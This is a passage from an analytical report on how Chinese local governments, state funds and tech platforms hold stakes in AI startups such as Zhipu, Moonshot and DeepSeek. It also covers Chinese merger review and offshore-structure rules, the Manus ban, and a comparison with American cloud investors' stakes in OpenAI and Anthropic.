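The stakes are calculated from the shares Zhipu issued and leave out any existing shares these investors bought or sold. The Hangzhou figure is the 2.46 billion yuan Zhipu raised in the rounds completed in May 2025, minus the amounts known to have come from others. At least 375 million yuan of the "more than 1 billion yuan" must therefore have come from other investors.

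Shanghai's contribution is also smaller than announced. Zhipu said in July 2025 that Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group had invested 1 billion yuan, but its new shares account for only half of that. The rest may have been used to buy existing shares, since several early investors sold theirs in August.

Local governments were a real alternative to the platforms as a source of funding for Zhipu. The investors in the table, excluding Hangzhou, supplied 3.45 billion yuan, about 41% of the 8.3 billion that Zhipu raised by selling new shares before it listed. DIGITIMES puts the total at more than 16 billion yuan, but Zhipu's share sales don't support that figure. Zhuhai alone invested 500 million yuan, as much as Tencent and Meituan combined in their main purchases of new shares.

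WireScreen puts the government's stake in Zhipu much lower. Citing the listing prospectus, it gives 4.9% for government bodies and 3.5% for Tsinghua University. The investors in the table, again without Hangzhou, would have held about 13% just after the listing. The 4.9% probably covers fewer shareholders. Some local funds also contain other investors' money, so counting their whole stakes overstates the government's own interest.

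On either count, the state holds too little of Zhipu to outvote the eight shareholders who act together and hold 30.2%. The local investors would also have to cooperate, but Chengdu, Tianjin and Shanghai each want the company's offices and spending for themselves.

Zhipu raised 1.95 billion yuan from state funds in Beijing and Tianjin before 16 January 2025, when the United States put it on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The listing therefore doesn't explain these investments.

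The investments have been extremely profitable, at least on paper. Zhuhai's 500 million yuan, about $70 million, bought shares that made up roughly 1.9% of Zhipu after the listing. By mid-June 2026 Jiang put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion:

1.9% × $95 billion = $1.8 billion

If Zhuhai kept its shares, it had made about 25 times its money in little more than a year. Few cities that invested can have expected such a return, but it will help officials elsewhere justify backing the next startup.

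Cities also want prestige. After the listing, the Beijing Municipal Government's web article *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented it as proof that Beijing was at the forefront of the global race in large models.

### Shanghai and StepFun

StepFun's state backing comes mostly from Shanghai, its home city. Shanghai's state-owned investment company and Tencent both joined its December 2024 funding round. Pudong Venture Capital, other Shanghai state investment vehicles and the state insurer China Life joined a round in January 2026, according to WireScreen. WireScreen's register for StepFun is too old to show their stakes.

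Pudong Venture Capital has backed both Shanghai's StepFun and its Beijing competitor, Zhipu. The fund therefore probably has aims beyond helping a local developer. It may want a return, or want both companies to open offices in Pudong.

Relying on state investors from one city is risky, as the fall of Shanghai's Party secretary and the pause in StepFun's listing showed. A startup with several Shanghai state shareholders is more exposed to upheaval in the city's leadership than Moonshot, whose government money comes from all over the country.

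### Moonshot's hidden government investors

Moonshot's Beijing company had 13 direct shareholders in August 2026, including Yang Zhilin with 51.8%, Tencent and several investment partnerships. None was a government body, but WireScreen, using its look-through method, found 18 government bodies that indirectly held a combined 18.1%.

| Government body | Look-through stake |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund | 7.4% |
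| Shenzhen's finance bureau | 2.7% |
| The central government's state-assets commission | 1.3% |
| Yangzhou's city government | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state-assets commission | 0.8% |
| Thirteen others | 0.1–0.6% each |

The largest of them, the social security council, manages a national reserve for pensions. The largest partnership on the register is a growth fund that owns 11.8% of the Beijing company. If the council's whole interest ran through that fund, the council must have supplied about 63% of the fund's money:

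63% × 11.8% = 7.4%

The government may hold its 18.1% through several funds. The growth fund and the next-largest fund, which invests in technology innovation, together hold 15.8%, so at least 2.3 percentage points must have come through other shareholders.

WireScreen also found 4.5% held by state enterprises and 3.6% by guidance funds, but it doesn't add these to the 18.1%. A city finance bureau may own part of a guidance fund, so adding the figures could count the same shares twice.

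The 18.1%, like Yang's 51.8%, applies only to the Beijing company, and Yang probably owns less than 35% of the whole group. If moving the offshore investors onto the Chinese register dilutes everyone already there in the same proportion, the government bodies would end up with about 12%:

18.1% × (35 / 51.8) = 12.2%

These government bodies will share in the profit if Moonshot does well. As investors in funds, they normally receive regular accounts and can sometimes object if a manager breaks the fund's rules. A city might have required local spending as a condition of investing. But the government bodies can't vote at Moonshot's shareholder meetings, appoint its directors or demand its research plans. The fund managers have whatever rights come with the shares. A limited partner that starts running a fund's business can lose its protection against the fund's debts.

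Officials could apply informal pressure, since a fund manager who hopes to raise the next fund from Shenzhen has reason to listen to Shenzhen's officials. But the manager would then have to persuade a founder who holds most of the votes on this register. The scattered ownership also makes coordination harder. Yangzhou, a city of about 4.6 million people near Nanjing, has no obvious business with Moonshot and may hold its 1% only because a fund manager liked the company.

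### DeepSeek's one outside vote

The Chinese state holds a stake in DeepSeek through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The fund put roughly 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's June 2026 round. By July it was a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, according to 敖's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026).

The fund could vote and was exempt from the five-year lock-up, unlike the outside investors in Liang Wenfeng's partnership, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. These terms come from unnamed people quoted by The Information, and The Standard's *China’s DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify them. The company register confirms that the fund holds its shares directly but doesn't show the other terms.

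The fund doesn't seem to have paid extra for its better terms. According to 叶 (2026), in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, it invested about 980 million yuan, while the amounts from the other outside investors add up to 30 billion. Those investors' partnership received 8.52% of DeepSeek:

0.98 billion / 0.28% = 350 billion yuan

30 billion / 8.52% = 352 billion yuan

Both sides therefore bought at almost the same valuation, which was also lower than the 400 billion yuan that Jiang reported. (It puts Tencent's June purchase at about 2.8% of DeepSeek, slightly more than the press valuation implied.)

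A 0.28% stake can't outvote Liang on anything, but it carries the rights that Chinese company law gives every direct shareholder of a limited company like DeepSeek. Such a shareholder can attend meetings, read board resolutions and financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounting books. It can also ask a court to cancel an improperly made decision. The investors in Liang's partnership aren't direct shareholders, so they have to rely on what he agreed to give them, reportedly some financial information and priority in later funding rounds.

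These rights will shrink when DeepSeek becomes a joint-stock company, as it must before listing in Shanghai. Shareholders of such companies generally need a 3% stake to inspect the accounting books. The exemption from the lock-up may also matter little, because the other investors' lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists, according to 财闻's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

The exception may reflect the fund's own rules. In the autumn, one state investor stayed out of DeepSeek's second round because it wasn't allowed to invest through such a structure, according to 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). But other state-owned institutions accepted shares without votes in that round, so there can't be a general rule against it.

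State investors supplied about 27% of the money raised in autumn, up from 2% in June. The amounts below, except the national fund's, are calculated from each investor's share of the new partnership.

| Investor | What it is | Billion yuan | Look-through stake bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Telecom operator | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | Investment bank | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life | Insurance | 5.0 | 0.8% |
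| China Telecom | Telecom operator | 3.0 | 0.5% |
| Two funds linked to CICC | Investment banking | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| National AI fund | Government fund | 1.0 | 0.2% |

These add up to 27 billion yuan, slightly less than 27% of the round, which would be 28.5 billion. A fund linked to SMIC, the partly state-owned chipmaker, put in about 1.7 billion, which could account for the difference.

The national fund doesn't appear among the reported members of the new partnership, and the registry figures suggest that it again bought its shares directly. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), while 智东西 put the partnership's part at 3,438,974 yuan. That leaves 32,237 yuan for someone else, out of a new total of 19,918,707:

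32,237 / 19,918,707 = 0.162%

0.162% × 615.5 billion yuan = 1.0 billion yuan

This is exactly what the fund reportedly invested. With the fund's diluted June shares, it makes up about 0.39% of DeepSeek. The state institutions in the partnership hold around ten times as much but, as 郑 reported, have no votes.

Several of these institutions have ordinary business reasons to invest. CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai, so it stands to earn fees as well as a return on its stake. The telecom operators have cloud services and business customers, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026), and could sell DeepSeek's models to those customers.

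### Influence that doesn't need shares

The state's strongest power over these companies is deciding whether they can operate. Since August 2023, a developer offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to file it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, which covers how the model answers politically sensitive questions. The regulator can keep a product off the market whether or not the state owns shares in the company.

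State customers matter too, most of all to Zhipu, which earns much of its money by installing models for governments and companies. A ministry or state-owned bank can ask for particular features or Chinese chips, and a supplier that refuses may lose the contract. These customers can therefore influence products, but they have little say in who runs the company.

Many cities also subsidise computing, often with vouchers that cover part of a startup's bill. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that these were typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Moonshot's cloud credits from Alibaba were worth nearly $400 million, so vouchers of this size can't end a leading developer's dependence on the platforms. Access to a large state-owned data centre could be worth far more than a voucher, but the terms of such deals are rarely public.

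Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party organisations operate inside them, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are three or more members. In a private company, the branch has no legal vote on business decisions, but it gives the Party a channel to staff and managers. Its influence depends heavily on who belongs to it. Of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a list that WireScreen uses, seven were Party members in February 2025, and only one of those was a chief executive.

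Golden shares, which are small government stakes with special rights, come closest to giving the state control through ownership. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller, and no report mentions a board seat or veto for the fund. None of the seven startups is publicly known to have a golden share. The government may have less reason to seek one in them than in ByteDance, whose Douyin app selects videos for hundreds of millions of people.

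### Is the state steering, or looking for returns?

One common explanation for the state's stakes is that the government is buying influence over a technology it considers strategic. Another is that local funds want profits, jobs and a famous company, much as they did when they backed electric cars and solar panels.

DeepSeek's rounds offer the best support for the first explanation. In June, the only outside investor with a vote was a national government fund. The state's share of the money rose sharply in the autumn, after DeepSeek had become one of China's most valuable private companies. According to 杨, many of the autumn investors also said that supporting Chinese models was one of their reasons for investing.

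But DeepSeek's founder largely dictated the terms. According to Jiang, people expected the state's chip fund to lead the June round, but Liang led it himself, and the national AI fund supplied only 2% of the money. His team asked who was behind every fund that wanted to invest, and in the autumn it turned down at least one investor that several fund managers had hoped to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told they couldn't negotiate. The government also decides whether DeepSeek may go public, so it could have demanded more if it had been intent on control.

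The other cases fit the second explanation better. Cities from Tianjin to Chengdu bought small stakes in the same company, apparently in exchange for local business. A Shanghai fund backed two rivals, and a pension reserve became Moonshot's largest known government investor through funds it doesn't manage. A government trying to build one national champion would have little reason to hold so many stakes in competing developers.

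The two motives can also work together. When Beijing declares AI a priority, local officials have a career reason to find an AI company to support, whatever they think of its prospects. The central government thus influences where the money goes without directing the startups themselves. Developers that might otherwise have had only the platforms as investors get more money, and officials in each city would be embarrassed if the company they backed failed.

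## Merger review and the rules on company structure

The Chinese state invests in the startups and also decides who may take control of them. Merger law probably didn't require Alibaba or Tencent to report most of their investments, because the stakes were too small to give control, the startups' sales were too low, or both. The rules on offshore parent companies and foreign buyers have affected the startups much more than merger law has.

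### The crackdown of 2020 and 2021

Until late 2020, China's internet companies rarely reported their mergers to the competition authority. Many had an offshore parent that controlled the Chinese business by contract, a structure known as a variable interest entity (VIE). It was generally thought that the authority wouldn't accept filings from companies with this structure, according to Slaughter and May's *Continued focus on tech*. In December 2020 the authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), made clear that deals involving VIEs had to follow the same rules as any others.

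SAMR also began punishing companies for old deals. Wolters Kluwer's *Huya/Douyu and Tencent/China Music Group* (2021) counts more than 50 decisions between December 2020 and August 2021 on deals that companies had not reported. In one, SAMR fined Tencent over its unreported 2013 purchase of 36.5% of Sogou, the search company started by Baichuan's founder. The law then capped such fines at 500,000 yuan (about $77,000), a small sum for Tencent. Six days after the fine, SAMR approved Tencent's full takeover of Sogou without conditions.

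SAMR was less lenient about Huya and DouYu, two video game live-streaming companies. Huya had more than 40% of the Chinese market and DouYu more than 30%. Tencent was the largest backer of both, with 47.41% of Huya and 37.21% of DouYu, according to S&P Global. It controlled Huya alone but shared control of DouYu with the founders, and a merger would have given it sole control of the combined company. On 10 July 2021 SAMR banned the merger, the first time China had blocked a deal between domestic technology companies.

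Besides the two companies' market share, SAMR worried that Tencent, which had over 40% of the online games market, could refuse to let rival streaming sites show its games. Tencent could also have kept other companies' games off the merged site, which they needed for publicity.

The platforms invested more cautiously after this. ByteDance broke up its strategic investment team in January 2022, and Tencent began giving its JD.com shares to its own shareholders. Merger law was only part of the reason. In April 2021 SAMR had fined Alibaba more than 18 billion yuan for abusing its market dominance, a case unrelated to acquisitions.

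### When a minority stake counts as control

An amended Anti-Monopoly Law took effect on 1 August 2022, according to Clifford Chance's *Merger Control in China* (2025). It raised the maximum fine for failing to report a deal that does not harm competition to 5 million yuan. If the deal may harm competition, the fine can reach 10% of the company's sales in the previous year. For a company with sales of 500 billion yuan, the maximum fine for such a deal rose from 500,000 yuan to 50 billion yuan.

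The law applies to an investment in three steps:

1. Does the investor gain control of the company or decisive influence over it, alone or with others? If not, merger review doesn't apply.
2. Do the parties' sales pass the filing thresholds? If they do, the investor must report the deal and wait for approval.
3. If the sales are too low, is there evidence that the deal may harm competition? If there is, SAMR can demand a filing anyway.

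The 2022 amendment wrote the power in the third step into the law. SAMR can use it only if the investor has gained control, so it can't call in a small stake just because the investor is a powerful company.

No fixed shareholding percentage amounts to control. According to Mondaq's guide to Chinese merger law, the main test is whether the investor can decide or block matters such as budgets, business plans, large investments and the choice of top managers. SAMR's *Provisions on the Review of Concentrations of Undertakings* also lists as factors the relationships between shareholders and any important business relationship between the investor and the company. A large cloud contract could therefore count as evidence of control.

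In 2023 SAMR added past attendance and voting at board and other decision-making meetings to the list. CMS takes this as a sign that SAMR may pay more attention to control in practice. For example, if the holders of only 60% of a company's shares usually vote, an investor with 36% has a majority of the votes cast.

Alibaba's stake in MiniMax almost certainly fails this test. Yan Junjie has most of the votes, and Alibaba has only one of the nine board seats. The best argument for decisive influence is Alibaba's large cloud contract with MiniMax, but MiniMax also rents computing from other companies, and Alibaba can't choose MiniMax's managers or set its budget.

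Tencent's DeepSeek stake fails even more clearly, because the shares carry no votes.

Alibaba's purchase of about 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024 is a much closer case. The stake was almost the same size as Tencent's holdings in Sogou and DouYu, which SAMR treated as giving Tencent at least shared control. If all Moonshot's shares carried equal votes, 36% would also have let Alibaba block changes to the Cayman parent's articles, which need a two-thirds majority, but lawyers usually regard that power as ordinary protection for a minority shareholder. A veto over Moonshot's budget or choice of chief executive would probably have given Alibaba joint control with Yang Zhilin, but it isn't publicly known whether Alibaba had one.

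### The startups' sales were too low

The government raised the filing thresholds in January 2024, just before news of Alibaba's Moonshot investment came out. A deal needs a filing if it meets the last condition in the table and either of the first two. The old figures come from Mondaq's *China increases merger filing thresholds and issues guidance on process* and the new ones from Baker McKenzie's *China*.

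| Sales in the previous financial year (yuan) | Before 2024 | Since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All parties together, worldwide | Over 10 billion | Over 12 billion |
| All parties together, in China | Over 2 billion | Over 4 billion |
| Each of at least two parties, in China | Over 400 million | Over 800 million |

SAMR expected the change to remove more than 30% of filings. Alibaba and Tencent each easily exceed every sales threshold on their own, so the filing requirement normally depends on whether the startup's sales in China exceed 800 million yuan (about $117 million).

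None of the four startups in the next table had reached that level by the end of 2025. The Zhipu and MiniMax figures come from Gordon, and the others are estimates.

| Startup | Sales in 2025 (million yuan) | Percentage of the 800 million line |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 724 worldwide | At most 91% |
| MiniMax | About 540 worldwide, of which 160 in China | 20% |
| Moonshot | Less than about 75 worldwide | Less than 10% |
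| DeepSeek | About 48 worldwide | At most 6% |

The Moonshot estimate starts from GMT8 Press's report that the company earned more in 20 days of early 2026 than in all of 2025. Its sales were still growing then, and by April they were running at $200 million a year, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. Even at April's rate, 20 days would have brought in only:

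$200 million × 20 / 365 = $11 million

For Alibaba's investments in early 2024, the relevant sales are those from 2023, which were smaller still. MiniMax's worldwide revenue that year was $3.5 million, about 3% of the threshold. Moonshot had no paid subscriptions even in 2024. So even if its 36% stake gave Alibaba joint control of Moonshot with Yang, the deal would have been far below the threshold.

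One important exception would arise if two platforms gained joint control of a startup. Both would count as parties to the deal, and their own sales would satisfy the test even if the startup had sold nothing. Platforms that invest in the same round therefore have a reason not to take vetoes over the startup's budget or managers.

Fewer deals will fall below the thresholds from 2027, because sales from 2026 will then count. Zhipu's revenue grew 132% in 2025. If nearly all its customers were in China, it needed to grow only 11% in 2026 to pass the 800 million yuan threshold. Moonshot's sales were running at $1 billion a year by August 2026, though much of that may have come from abroad. A platform that wants to turn a small stake in either company into control may well have to seek SAMR's approval first.

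### Lack of jurisdiction or tolerance?

SAMR could have reviewed the Moonshot purchase despite the low sales if it thought Alibaba had gained control. SAMR's reasoning about Huya and DouYu would apply fairly easily to AI. A platform that controlled one startup could refuse computing to that startup's rivals, much as Tencent could have refused to license its games. It could also keep rival chatbots out of its apps.

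It would still have been hard to show in early 2024 that Alibaba's purchase was likely to harm competition. Moonshot was less than a year old and had dozens of competitors. Startups could also rent computing power from Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu, although advanced chips were scarce everywhere.

If SAMR has never examined the platforms' AI stakes, the simplest explanation is that most of those stakes fall outside its jurisdiction. Officials may also have chosen not to interfere because they want the startups to have money. Government funds have invested alongside the platforms, as in Baichuan's 2024 round. But this second explanation is needed only for a deal such as Moonshot's, where SAMR might have had the power to act.

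The government also had a chance to extend that jurisdiction and decided against it. A 2022 draft of the thresholds included a test for "killer acquisitions", in which a large company takes over a promising rival to get rid of it. As China Briefing's *China’s 2024 Revision to M&A Regulations* describes it, the test concerned buyers with Chinese sales above 100 billion yuan and targets worth at least 800 million yuan that made more than a third of their sales in China. (China Briefing presents the conditions for the buyer and the target as alternatives, but the draft required both.)

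Moonshot's $2.5 billion valuation was more than 20 times the proposed minimum for reporting, so Alibaba would have had to report its purchase if it gained control. Based on MiniMax's 2025 figures, its investors would not have had to report their purchases, because only about 30% of its revenue came from China.

China Briefing suggests that the State Council dropped the test because it would have been hard to apply and might have discouraged deals. Neither reason is specific to AI. Still, the decision means that the lack of jurisdiction is partly a result of policy, so the two explanations overlap.

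### Pressure to dismantle offshore parents

Chinese companies that want to list abroad or in Hong Kong have to file their plans with another regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission. In March 2026 the commission said it had told some "red chips", companies with offshore parents and mainly Chinese operations, to dismantle that structure, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). The alternative is to list H-shares, shares in the Chinese company itself that trade in Hong Kong.

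The regulator hasn't formally banned VIEs, but it rarely approves them, and a company that wants to keep its VIE has to show that it needs one. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that only 28 of the 470 filings (6%) since the current system began in 2023 involved VIEs. By mid-April 2026 the regulator had cleared only one VIE filing that year, for the Hangzhou company Manycore Tech.

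MiniMax had listed in January with its Cayman Islands parent in place, and Zhipu already had a Chinese parent. StepFun and Moonshot were the two leading startups still affected by the change from the old practice to the new policy.

StepFun moved first, turning its Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April 2026, the form it needed to list H-shares. Much of its money came from Chinese state investors, who need official approval to hold shares in an offshore parent. StepFun would also have struggled to explain why it needed an offshore parent when so much of its money was domestic.

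Moonshot had more reason to resist because it had raised over $2.2 billion offshore by April. It first asked for an exemption, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In May it dropped the request and told shareholders that it would dismantle its offshore structure.

Caixin estimated that a full unwinding takes 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot's was still unfinished six months after its announcement.

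The Chinese register may already have shown the changes that summer. Caixin put Yang's stake in the Beijing company at 79% in April, and WireScreen put it at 51.8% in August. Yang didn't necessarily sell any shares, because the percentage would also fall if the company issued new shares to other investors.

### What happens to foreign investors' shares

In a typical unwinding, the offshore parent buys back or cancels an investor's shares, and the investor receives a matching stake in the Chinese company. An investor with 10% of the Cayman parent should end up with about 10% of the Chinese company if it has no other shareholders. If it does, everyone must agree on how to combine the two shareholder registers.

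The exchange can be expensive. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) mentions taxes of 10–20%. Suppose an investor paid $100 million for shares now worth $1 billion. If the authorities treat the exchange as a sale and tax the gain at 10%, the investor owes:

10% × ($1,000 million − $100 million) = $90 million

That is nearly as much as the original investment, and the investor has received no cash to pay it with. Early investors have the most to lose because they have the largest gains.

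Investors may also have to renegotiate their special rights. Caixin names redemption rights, exit terms and share options as difficult points for Moonshot. Alibaba could ask for something in return for agreeing to new contracts, but it also wants the listing to succeed.

Moonshot said foreign investors could stay through a planned joint venture, KrASIA reported in *Moonshot AI plans IPO revamp*. Chinese rules generally limit foreigners to 50% of a telecommunications business and require a joint venture with a Chinese partner, according to a listing document filed in Hong Kong. If Moonshot's main company needs a licence covered by that limit, its foreign shareholders may have to keep their combined stake below half.

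It isn't obvious which investors count as foreign. The listed parents of Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies, although their businesses are Chinese. Both can hold shares through Chinese subsidiaries or affiliates, and Tencent already appears on the Beijing company's register through an investment vehicle.

Once Moonshot lists, its existing shareholders will probably have to wait a year to sell, because Chinese company law bars existing shareholders from selling in the first year after a listing. Alibaba's older shares in MiniMax, whose parent is offshore, faced only a partial six-month restriction.

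### Why China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus

An offshore parent once made it easier to sell a Chinese startup to a foreign company. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, tried to go further. It moved to Singapore in July 2025 and was earning $100 million a year by December, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes how Manus also dissolved its original Chinese company and set up a new holding structure in the Cayman Islands and Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

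On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, banned the purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. Gordon had reported two weeks earlier that two of Manus's co-founders were barred from leaving China. The ban was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company, and O'Melveny suggests the wording was meant to show that officials were looking past the legal structure to the Chinese business behind it.

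The commission acted under China's security review of foreign investment, which is separate from merger law. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, writes that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the current rules, which date from 2021. In sensitive fields, including important information technology, a foreign investor must file before taking control. Control includes the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even with less than half the shares.

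China's security review of foreign investment has no sales threshold like the one that exempts most AI startups from merger filings. If an American company had bought 36% of Moonshot in 2024 on Alibaba's terms, it might well have had to ask for approval, and security officials could have objected even though Moonshot had almost no revenue.

Zhou, a lawyer, infers that the commission wanted to stop Chinese AI technology, data and skilled people from moving to an American competitor, and to discourage other startups from leaving China to avoid its rules. The circumstances support this inference. Manus had already closed its Chinese operations, so the commission can't have been concerned only with the ownership of a company inside China.

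Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* discusses the Manus ban together with the pressure on offshore listings. Both make it harder for a startup to use a foreign parent to escape Chinese supervision. They came from different agencies, however, and their timing doesn't prove that the agencies planned them together.

Moving abroad can also create problems with the United States. Morgan Lewis points out that when China claims authority over a company that has left, American officials gain evidence that the company is still Chinese. The U.S. government could then restrict American investment in the company even if its founder has given up the Chinese market.

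The ban doesn't stop foreigners from holding small stakes, and Moonshot's foreign investors can apparently remain. But it makes a sale to an American technology company a poor plan for a leading Chinese startup. The startup's investors will have to rely mainly on a listing or a Chinese buyer, and the platforms are among the few Chinese companies that could afford to buy it.

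## Comparison with American partnerships

American cloud companies also own minority stakes in AI developers that compete with them. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in New York on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Alibaba's 11.36% stake in MiniMax is a slightly smaller percentage, but Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion at the offer price, more than 100 times the value of Alibaba's MiniMax shares at the price of MiniMax's July share sale.

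The table compares the two main American partnerships with three Chinese ones.

| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon and Google in Anthropic | Alibaba in MiniMax | Alibaba in Moonshot | Tencent in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | About 27%, probably falling | 14.6% and 13.4% | 11.36% | About 20% (estimate) | About 3.7% (estimate) |
| Share paid in computing | Accounts differ | None known | Unknown | Just under half of the early purchase | None known |
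| Exclusivity | Ended in April 2026 | None, but Amazon is the main cloud | None | Credits work only on Alibaba's cloud | None known |
| Rights to models | Licence until 2032 | Resale | Paid access | Resale, with shared revenue | None known |
| Board and votes | No seat | No seats or votes | One seat in nine, about 3.7% of votes | Unknown | No votes |
| Rival backers | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Tencent | Tencent, Meituan | Meituan, JD.com and others |
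| Distribution | Microsoft's cloud and office software | Cloud marketplaces, 44% of revenue | Sales to Alibaba, 0.4% of revenue | Alibaba's Model Studio | Tencent's Yuanbao |
| Role of government | Early access to models | Early access, a forced withdrawal, a Pentagon blacklisting | No state stake known | Small indirect stakes, pressure over its offshore parent | National fund with a small voting stake |

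### What the American percentages leave out

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI dates from an October 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against profit. Microsoft (2025) put its holding at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 still gave both figures, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*.

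They are probably out of date. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake will fall to:

27% × 730 / 840 = 23.5%

The Japanese investor SoftBank paid the last third of its $30 billion investment in OpenAI on 1 October, which brought its stake to about 13%, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). That timing may be why Microsoft's June figure shows no dilution.

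Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and also holds convertible notes from loans it made to the company in 2023 and 2024. The notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with the $83 the public paid, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but its contract bars conversions that would take the stake above 12%. Amazon already holds more than 12% of the issued shares, so the contract presumably measures its stake against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic may issue later.

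Lichtenberg reports that Amazon could have waived this limit for the listing but chose not to. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) argues that big technology companies avoid controlling positions only because those would raise "red flags". Amazon's choice fits that view, but there is also a good financial reason to keep some of the notes, since lenders are repaid before shareholders if a company fails.

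### Computing commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these sums even if it doesn't use the computing. A further $44.9 billion for Microsoft brings the total to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. By contrast, MiniMax's spending with Alibaba is capped at $1.2 billion over three years and has no minimum.

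Much of this difference comes from the size of the companies. Spread evenly over the contracts, Anthropic's minimum payments to its two largest investors are:

$121.3 billion / 7.33 years + $110 billion / 10 years = $27.5 billion a year

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the minimums it has to spend with its two main investors equal about 40% of its revenue. MiniMax spent a larger share of its revenue, 65%, with its main investor, Alibaba, in the first half of 2026.

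The obligation is still a real difference, because if customers left, MiniMax could order less computing, while Anthropic would still owe its minimums. Sean points out that Anthropic has some protection because it pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. It also isn't tied to any one of them. Its computing commitments to all suppliers total $895.4 billion, of which the three clouds account for less than a third.

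The American investors have also made some of their funding conditional. Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon can tie some of its funding to computing capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. Under a condition like Google's, a developer that missed its revenue target might lose funding just when it needed more. No comparable conditions are public for the Chinese deals.

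Alibaba's use of cloud credits to buy part of Moonshot looks less unusual beside one of these contracts. Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for the chips. Anthropic never receives the money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for three years would grow to:

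$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 / 4)^12 = $1.31 billion

Moonshot gave up shares in exchange for computing power and owed nothing afterwards, whereas Anthropic keeps more of its shares at first but takes on a growing debt.

How Microsoft paid for its OpenAI stake is less clear. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft gave OpenAI cash to spend on Microsoft's cloud, while Siegler describes the original deal as computing traded for a share of profits. According to CentrumXP, Microsoft had supplied $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion by mid-2026 and recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in that financial year. Even if OpenAI had spent Microsoft's entire investment on Microsoft's services that year, more than half of the revenue would still have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

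Microsoft now depends on OpenAI for revenue far more than Alibaba depends on MiniMax. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). MiniMax's purchases were about 0.6% of Alibaba's cloud revenue earlier in the year. Microsoft would suffer badly if OpenAI failed or moved its work elsewhere, which gives OpenAI bargaining power that no Chinese startup is known to have with a platform.

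### Rights to use and sell the models

Microsoft negotiated rights that go well beyond owning shares. Under the October 2025 agreement, it could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. This included the models' weights, the learned numbers that make them work, so Microsoft could run the models on its own machines and build them into its own products. Other developers could buy API access to OpenAI's models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This exclusivity was to last until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work.

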